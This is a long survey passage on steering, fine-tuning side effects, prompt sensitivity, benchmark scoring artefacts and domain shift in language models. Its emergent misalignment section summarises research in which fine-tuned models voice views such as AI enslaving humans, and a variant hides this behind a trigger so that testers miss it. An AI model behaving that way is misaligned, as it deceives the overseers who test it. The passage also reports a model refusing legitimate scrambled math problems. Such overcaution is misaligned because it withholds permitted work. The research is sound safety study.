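How well steering works depends on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SteerEval to measure this. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels of detail. For example, the model should express autonomy at the broadest level, do so by describing a self-directed choice at the middle level, and use the word "self-authored" at the finest level.

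The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. Besides DiffMean, the steering methods included PCA, which uses the direction in which the hidden states vary most, and RePS, which learns the vector by training on preferred and rejected answers.

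On Gemma 2 9B, PCA's score fell from 1.67 at the broadest level to 0.05 at the finest, DiffMean's from 2.76 to 0.07, and RePS's from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting stayed near 3 throughout. These averages come from Xu and colleagues' text. Averaging the three subjects in their main table gives slightly higher numbers, possibly because the averages in the text also include a separate set of concepts about reasoning.

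DiffMean's scores drop sharply only at the finest level. In the main table, it averages 3.00 at the broadest level, 2.85 at the middle one and 0.09 at the finest, barely above the unsteered model's 0.07. At the two broader levels, DiffMean is close to prompting, which averages 2.96 and 3.21.

The finest level also favours prompting by design, because the output must contain a literal string and a prompt can simply name it. A steering vector has to produce the word "self-authored" from an average over many texts in which that word appears only occasionally, and the software adds the same vector at every position. The result is good evidence that simple steering vectors cannot place a particular word, but weaker evidence about other kinds of precision, such as making a letter slightly more formal.

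AxBench gave a much bleaker picture of steering a year earlier. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work them into answers to unrelated instructions. They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. Detection scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and steering scores from 0 to 2:

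| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to hidden states) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the parameters) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

DiffMean was the best method for detecting concepts but a poor one for steering, so a direction can track a concept reliably without being much use for producing it. The gap between prompting and DiffMean was also wider on the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to almost 1.1 on the 9-billion one, while DiffMean's hardly changed.

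AxBench and SteerEval contradict each other less than their DiffMean scores suggest. AxBench takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of features inside the model, and Wu and colleagues note that these descriptions lean towards particular words. Many of the concepts may therefore be closer to SteerEval's finest level than to its broadest.

The descriptions also hurt the results of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher steers by fixing one feature at a high value. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features by matching them with the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a strength for each feature separately. With labels from several of the forums, steering then scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. It still trailed prompting, which also improved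 with the simpler labels. They describe the technique as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it suits products. They also found that some answers plainly included the requested topic but received a concept score of 0, so the judge's scores probably somewhat understate how well steering works.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these scores are averages, which can hide inputs where a vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs in 40 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. They used Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B, both now old. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. A positive slope means the vector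 pushes the model towards the intended answer.

In several of the sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. If the slope is 2 for 60% of questions and −1 for the other 40%, the average is a respectable 0.8, but the control would be nearly useless to a user.

Some of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour. The vectors often worked better when the intended answer was labelled "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", though the label that worked better differed between sets. The researchers had already balanced the labels in the data used to build the vectors, so balancing is not enough to prevent this.

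The vectors also tended to weaken when Tan and colleagues changed the system message or added an instruction to the prompt. They transferred best between prompts that already produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model. This limits their value, because developers usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not show on its own. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still treats the unreliable size of the effect as unsolved.

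A steering vector that does work usually changes other behaviours as well. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored 67 behaviours while steering one at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general.

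About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. For instance, steering towards initiative also tends to make explanations longer. Other effects were harder to predict. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

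This asymmetry undermines a common safety check, which measures the angle between two steering vectors. The angle is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict opposite effects of A on B and B on A. A vector's similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests did not predict its effect on refusals either. Ong and colleagues had more success modeling how the added vector travels through the later layers. For the side effects it flagged, their method predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, without using any steered text.

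### When steering starts to work

Experiments during pretraining suggest that steering requires more than a model having learned the relevant concept. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, used saved copies of Crystal, an open model, from different points in its training. They fine-tuned each copy a little so that it could hold a conversation, then added vectors for six emotions and had ChatGPT rate the result.

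The vector for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Before then, the model could already express anger when prompted to. Fear became steerable about as early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and still responded weakly at the end of training.

She and colleagues attribute the change to how the model arranges its hidden states. Steering shifts these states linearly, so it needs states with and without the concept to lie in clearly different directions. Until about 48% of the way through training, the directions they extracted for anger looked like noise. The timing is less certain than the general pattern because they added every vector at the same strength. The typical size of a hidden state can change during training, so a strength that was too weak or too strong for an early checkpoint might have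 suited a later one.

If the explanation is right, a model can produce output with a given property when asked and still have no simple internal representation that can be used to control that property. More training might create one, but some emotions remained hard to steer in the fully trained model.

### Fine-tuning on one task and changing others

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so its effects can appear in any later conversation without a special prompt or steering vector. Kumar and colleagues showed that it can lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by distorting pretrained features. In 2025, researchers found that it can also change a model's behavior on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

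Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance.

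In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. When the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, rather than on the code itself. A model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests also rarely volunteered misaligned views when asked an innocent question.

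In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its answers on other subjects were also misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Emergent misalignment does not depend on code or on one model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. The effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

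The leading explanation is that the model learns a character instead of a task. The training examples of flawed code fit both a writer with a narrow habit of leaving flaws and a writer who is malicious in general, so this resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. In support of this explanation, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder feature associated with toxic characters became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Steering towards this feature produced misaligned answers in an ordinary model, and steering away from it reduced them in a misaligned one. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

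The training sets in these experiments were full of deliberately harmful answers, and a hospital's own letters are not, so the results do not mean that every fine-tuned model becomes hostile. But the medical version is uncomfortably close to the hospital's situation, and a test limited to discharge letters would miss a change in how the assistant answers everything else.

### Precision, breadth and cost

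Constrained decoding is the most precise of these methods, but it can enforce only what a grammar can express. If the hospital's database needs a drug code in a fixed format, no other method can guarantee one. Enforcing the format may leave accuracy unchanged or lower it by tens of percentage points, depending on the model. The hospital can measure the effect on its own records before it commits.

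Prompts work better than steering vectors when the output must contain an exact word or fact. Steering is more competitive for broad traits such as warmth, but it can make the prose less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits, but coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering did poorly at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge, and at precise formatting. Both SteerEval and AxBench found that models follow instructions less well as steering gets stronger, so strengthening a trait eventually makes a model less useful.

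Activation steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which most users of the leading commercial models don't have. Nearly all the evidence here comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. In AxBench, prompting improved with model size but DiffMean did not. This makes it doubtful that simple steering vectors would catch up with prompting on larger models, though two sizes of one model are weak evidence of a trend.

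Fine-tuning has the widest reach. It can also be precise when the training reward directly measures the desired property, as in Chang and colleagues' reinforcement learning for reading difficulty and formality. But its side effects are the hardest to find, since they can appear on any subject. In AxBench, the fine-tuning methods LoRA and LoReFT both scored below a written prompt at adding a concept. A hospital that only wants warmer letters could first try adding a sentence to the prompt, which is easier than fine-tuning and can be deleted if it causes harm.

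## Experiments that change the wording or form of a task

Researchers test for brittleness by rewording a request or changing the form of a problem and comparing the results. These results depend on the scoring as well as the model, because a reworded question can lead a model to give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise.

### Early findings on prompt format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed prompt details that carry no meaning, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. The median difference was about 7.5 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

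*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises the larger experiments that followed. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, using more than 6.5 million cases, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. By 2025, researchers widely regarded prompt sensitivity as a basic weakness of language models.

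### How scoring exaggerated the effect

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of models' measured sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and compared rigid scoring rules with an LLM judge.

For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, without reading a written answer. This can go wrong when the template requires other words before the answer. One of the 12 templates required replies in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction puts nearly all its probability on "I" as the first token. If the scoring program looks for a letter in that position, it compares tiny probabilities, perhaps 0.0004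 for A and 0.0003 for B, and their order may have little to do with the answer the model would have written.

With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, but it fell to 0.5 points when a judge compared the written answers with the correct ones.

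The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this consistency with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Good scoring must accept every correct form of an answer, but it does not require a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

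Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the judge gave nearly the same results, which is some evidence that the choice of judge was not hiding real differences. Human graders also agreed closely with the judge on all the benchmarks except NarrativeQA, which asks free-form questions about stories. People also disagreed more with each other on that benchmark.

With good scoring, the rank correlation for the same four models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Small changes in accuracy can reorder models with similar scores, so the remaining instability may reflect how close the models were more than their brittleness.

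Hua and colleagues also retested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. They conclude that the variability was always an artefact of evaluation, not a real problem that newer models have fixed. Such artefacts probably explain much of the variability reported in the early literature, but not necessarily the 76-point gap. Sclar and colleagues found that gap in a base model, which, unlike Llama-2-7B-Chat, has had no post-training to help it recognise questions.

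### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's average accuracy can stay the same across wordings while its individual answers change. Suppose a hospital asks a model one question about each of 100 patients, using two different wordings, and the model answers 85 correctly each time. If eight answers are right only with the first wording and eight only with the second, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings is zero, but whether 16 of the patients get a correct answer depends on the wording.

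Hua and colleagues' own data contain many such cases. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
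| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

For the remaining 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain these changes.

Some of the templates changed more than the wording. On MATH they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, and one NarrativeQA template presented the story as a fragment from the "Galactic Chronicles". On the other hand, a question counts as stable if the model gets it wrong every time, even if it gives 12 different wrong answers, so the model may have given the same answer every time on fewer than 73% of questions.

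Hua and colleagues read the 73% as further evidence of robustness. That is reasonable for ranking models, since the changes largely cancel out, but it is less reassuring for a doctor with a single question about a single patient. The 45-point gap that Cao and colleagues found reflects the doctor's situation, because they compared wordings for each request separately. However, choosing the best and worst of many attempts produces a gap even when the differences are random, so the 45 points overstate the effect of a typical rewording.

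The kind of rewording also matters. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes to the surface form of a prompt did the most damage, while paraphrases written by a language model were comparatively harmless and sometimes improved the results of open-weight models. One possible reason is that a language model standardises the text as it paraphrases. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write paraphrases for their templates, so their experiment may underestimate the effect of how people really type. Liu and Chu's finding that typing errors usually move a model's hidden state further than synonyms do is consistent with this.

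### Rewording questions about patients

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) notes that most healthcare studies have measured accuracy, reasoning and safety rather than how often rewording changes a model's answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier clinical work by Hager and colleagues, in which performance varied by 8% to 50% with the phrasing and by 5% to 18% with the order of the information. Both ranges are far larger than the half a point reported by Hua and colleagues.

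In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 medical exam questions, first replacing words and then restructuring sentences. The abstract says the models "often break down" under restructuring, which is more alarming than the data support. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95%. A valid response is not necessarily correct, though the conclusion refers to similar figures as accuracy.

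Some of the changes also altered the meaning of the text. One replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to a patient's chest, with "stethoscope", the instrument. More worryingly, restructuring the prompt in one case changed a diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary oedema, which needs different treatment. A single case shows that this can happen, but not how often. GPT-3.5 and the two BERT-based models in the test are also long out of date.

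Adding irrelevant text to a question may harm performance more than rewording it. Alkaeed summarises RAmBLA, a 2024 test in which distracting sentences lowered performance on biomedical questions by 20% for Llama 2 7B and 38% for a Mistral model. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more stable. This is a realistic problem because hospital notes contain many details irrelevant to any given question.

### What makes a model or a prompt steadier

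Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open-weight models by looking at how words combine to support an answer. Let v be the log odds that the model gives to the correct answer when it can see only some of the words. The interaction effect of a set of words S is

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'})$$

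where x_{S'} is the input with every word outside S' masked. For "blood thinner", this means taking v with both words visible, subtracting v for each word alone, and adding v with neither. If these values are 2.0, −0.8, −0.9 and −1.0, the interaction is 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 2.7. The two words together support the answer much more than their separate effects would suggest.

The researchers then changed small details of the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and compared the old effect I with the new effect Î:

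$$\frac{|I_S-\hat I_S|}{\tfrac12\left(|I_S|+|\hat I_S|\right)}$$

The score is 0 if an interaction's effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Averaged over the important interactions, the score ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A score of 1.27 would result if every interaction shrank to 22% of its original size.

The models may be less chaotic than these high scores suggest, because the measure is strict. Any change of sign scores 2, even if the effect only goes from slightly positive to slightly negative. In the cases that Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer did not. Much of the internal instability therefore doesn't change the answer, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an answer will change.

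Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were almost always steadier than their base models.
- Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the prompt can send the text through different parts.
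- Adding worked examples to the prompt helped, and for most models the first example helped most.

The same factors helped when the researchers paraphrased or reordered instructions for open-ended tasks, but none removes the problem completely. Sclar and colleagues had already found that sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning.

Some prompts also give more stable results than others. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions, generated ten variants of each, and had one model, Qwen-plus, answer all 132,000 prompts. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had less variation between variants. The relation was strong (R² = 0.70), and Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law.

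Part of the relation is arithmetic, because a single failure both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. If all 11 answers score 95, the average is 95 and the standard deviation is 0. If one drops to 40, the average falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. The judge's instructions probably added to the variation, because they required it to use the whole scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences. Some variants also went beyond rewording by burying the request in unrelated stories or making it deliberately vague.

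The researchers rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit instructions. For programming tasks, this reduced the standard deviation of the judge's scores from 13.0 to 7.7 and raised the average from 77 to 83. For health questions, the standard deviation fell from 8.7 to 4.3, but the average also fell, from 83.5 to 81.5. In one example, the original prompt asked only for a sorted list, while the rewritten prompt named a particular sorting algorithm. Answers to the more specific prompt are more alike partly because fewer answers are correct. A doctor could get the same benefit by asking for the diagnosis, the drug changes with their doses and the follow-up dates instead of "a summary".

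### New numbers and longer puzzles

Other experiments alter the problem itself to test whether a model has learned a method or only a familiar pattern. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 school-level word problems into templates and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions, and models tended to do worse when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered scores by up to 65%. When a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, for example, models often subtracted those five from the total.

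The variation in scores between versions is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems. For a model that answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, chance can produce a standard deviation of up to √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. New numbers can also make the sums harder, so a wrong answer may reflect poor arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. The losses from adding irrelevant remarks are stronger evidence, because they were too large to be chance and the remarks required no extra calculation.

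*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that got longer while the rules stayed the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks increased.

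Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long answer. A full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Even at two tokens per move, that exceeds the experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution, yet the scoring counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that produced the moves for a large tower.

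He was right about the impossible puzzles and the longest towers. But a ten-disk tower takes only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and the models were already failing at about that size. Writing a program is also a different skill from carrying out a thousand steps without a mistake.

### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried to avoid these difficulties by leaving the mathematics untouched. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and changed only how the text was presented. A short program could undo each of the 13 changes exactly:

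| Kind of change | Versions |
|---|---|
| Substitution | "not not" before numbers and adjectives; words redefined as their opposites; terms wrapped in meaningless symbols |
| Mixing with a second problem | alternating lines, words or characters |
| Reversal | order of sentences; order of words; letters within each word |
| Layout | zigzag over several rows; around the edge of a rectangle; back and forth along rows; up and down columns |

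Except in the "not not" version, the researchers explained the change in the prompt and told the model to restore the original text before solving the problem. They tested eight models, giving the three commercial models 8 attempts per problem and the open-weight ones 16.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost up to 54%, with average losses of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that rearranged individual characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is a failure that the user can see, and it gives little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

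Accuracy differed greatly between changes, which the averages don't show. All eight models did relatively well on substitutions, which are the closest of the 13 changes to ordinary rewording. The open-weight models did worst when the change broke words into characters. A common word like "prime" may be a single token that becomes five unfamiliar ones when letters from another problem are placed between its letters. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on some of these versions. When the text ran back and forth along rows, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3 scored 16%. When it ran up and down columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%.

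The changes probably make the problems harder, although Golikov and colleagues maintain that they do not, because a person with pen and paper could easily decode the text. Restoring several hundred characters from a grid is an additional task, and a single misread digit changes the answer. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed to decode the text, even if it could have solved the decoded problem. This makes the benchmark a good test of careful work on strange input, but only an indirect test of brittleness in the usual sense.

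The token limit may also explain some failures, because an answer that reached 32,000 tokens without finishing counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle version and got nothing right, so many of its attempts may have reached the limit. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column version, so at most about 40% of its attempts can have reached the limit. It scored 1%, so the limit cannot explain most of its failures.

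### Several problems in one query

To remove decoding from the test, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when it had to solve others first. The commercial models were less affected, but the researchers tested them only with a single problem and with four in a row because of the high cost.

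Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's own earlier reasoning. Self-attention divides a fixed total weight among everything the model has read and written. While three smaller open-weight models worked on the fourth problem, their middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of this weight to the first three problems. The researchers argue that this distracts the model, and that future models should be able to clear their working notes between steps.

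The measurement shows where the model attended, but not that this caused the errors. A stronger test would block attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovered. The length limit may also contribute to the errors. Each run had 128,000 tokens for all the problems, so a model that used 35,000 on each of the first three would have 23,000 left for the fourth. Golikov and colleagues report how many runs reached the limit, but their accuracy figures combine these runs with genuine mistakes.

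The decline resembles Laban and Hayashi's finding that a model's own earlier drafts make its later answers worse, so starting a new conversation for each task is again a simple precaution.

### What physicists found in the answer keys

Hua and colleagues asked whether poor scoring exaggerates the effect of wording. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether poor scoring had also caused models' low scores in physics. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined questions in their own fields from six physics benchmarks, along with the reference answers and the models' responses.

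Of 308 apparent errors, 194 were attributed to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the scoring and only 19 to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the scoring program compared the expressions as written and gave no credit. Another question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

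The researchers then corrected the scoring, repaired or removed faulty questions, and tested the models again. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged over several attempts. Its last column multiplies each score by the number of questions:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5, 78.5 |
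| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13, 70 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83, 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5, 91.25 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5, 42.75 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6, 47.25 |

On four of the benchmarks, the number of correct answers rose sharply even though there were fewer questions. On UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, it fell slightly, so the higher percentages there depend on removing questions. Removing questions is legitimate if they had no valid answer, but the audit of these two benchmarks was one-sided. The experts reviewed only questions on which the original scoring had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in a preliminary run, so faulty questions on which the model happened to get credit stayed in the test.

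CritPt gives stronger evidence that the scoring was at fault. With the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions the experts had audited. However, the original score covered all 70 questions. The official answers are also not public, so the experts worked out their own.

Models still scored very differently on the corrected HLE-Physics. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, scored 72.8%, close to GPT-5.6-Sol, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 38.8%. Some of that gap may exist because the two larger models could use tools such as web search and Qwen could not.

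The leading model also made real mistakes. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two acceptable answers in four attempts. One problem asked for the sum of three factors. The model got the physics right and correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it gave the sum of their reciprocals. A better scoring program would still mark those answers wrong.

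### How much brittleness remains

With good scoring, ordinary rewording has little effect on the average accuracy of models trained to follow instructions. In Hua and colleagues' test on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was between 0.5 and 1.1 points for the four open-weight models. The view that measurement error explains the large differences in benchmark scores is therefore largely right, at least for paraphrased instructions and modern chat models.

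Rigid scoring is a much weaker explanation for changes in individual answers. People who read the answers themselves found that correctness changed on 27% of questions, so rigid scoring cannot be the cause. However, their check covered only Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1 mini. The leading models of 2026 probably do better, since sensitivity falls with size in the models that Qin and colleagues tested, but we would need a comparable human check of those models to know by how much.

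The evidence on the leading commercial models is mixed. *Brittlebench* reports that input changes lower their scores by about as many points as they lower those of open-weight models, even though the commercial models score higher on average. Golikov and colleagues found that far more drastic changes barely affected GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, they told the models how the text had been changed and instructed them to restore it first, and they ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. A typing error comes with no such warning, which may be why a smaller change can do as much harm as a more drastic one.

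Brittleness is clearest in the smaller open-weight models, which lost about half their accuracy on scrambled problems and did worse when they had to solve several problems in a row. These are also the models that a clinic with little money or computing power is most likely to use, because some can run on an ordinary computer processor, as *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* points out.

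## Comparisons across domains, image types and languages

When a model scores 90% in one subject and 75% in another, it may be weaker in the second subject, or the second test may be harder. To tell which, researchers need something else to compare the scores with.

### Source drop and target drop

Suppose the hospital's follow-up classifier is right on 90% of notes from cardiology, where the hospital trained it, and on 75% of notes from ophthalmology. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call this fall of 15 points the source drop. They then ask how the same kind of model would do after training on ophthalmology notes. If it would score 78%, the target drop is only 3 points:

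$$\text{source drop}=90-75=15,\qquad \text{target drop}=78-75=3$$

The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two models' scores on their home domains, here 90 − 78 = 12. Training on the wrong department therefore lowered the score by 3 points. The other 12 may come from harder notes, but mistakes in the ophthalmology labels would have the same effect.

If the ophthalmology model had scored only 70%, the target drop would be −5, and training on eye notes would not have helped. Moving to an easier domain can hide a loss and make a model look robust. For example, a model that scores 70% on its original domain and 85% on a new one has a target drop of 5 points if training on the new domain would give 90%.

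Calderon and colleagues measured performance drops in more than 14,000 transfers between domains, using 21 models and seven language tasks. They fine-tuned the smaller models on the source domain and gave the larger ones, including GPT-4, only a few worked examples from it in the prompt. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. When DeBERTa-L, a fine-tuned model with 435 million parameters, had to identify what customer reviews praised or criticised, its average score fell from 72.0 to 50.2 after the change of domain. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it lost less than half a point.

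GPT-4's worst source drop on the review task was 28.9 points, but its worst target drop was 6.9. Across the study, large source drops occurred mostly because the target domains were harder. Reporting only the source drop therefore exaggerates the problem when a test is built from deliberately difficult material.

For users of large pretrained models, however, the target drop can understate the problem. GPT-4's "trained on the target" score came from the same model with target examples in its prompt. If a model has learned little about eyes, it will do badly with either set of examples, and the target drop will be close to zero even though the doctor gets poor letters. A better reference would be a version of the model pretrained on more ophthalmology, which only the developer could make.

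The domain-adaptation bound suggests that models should lose more performance when they transfer between domains that differ more. Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between domains by comparing how often each word appears in them. For models fine-tuned to tell positive from negative reviews, this distance had a correlation of 0.73 with the target drop. For the prompted models, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.26 on every task, so word frequencies would be of little use to a hospital trying to predict where a chat assistant will do badly.

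### Effective robustness and the case of CLIP

Researchers who study images have used another reference point: the performance of other models. If they plot many classifiers by accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on a shifted set, such as drawings, the points tend to lie near a line. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above that line:

$$\rho = a_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(a_{\text{ordinary}})$$

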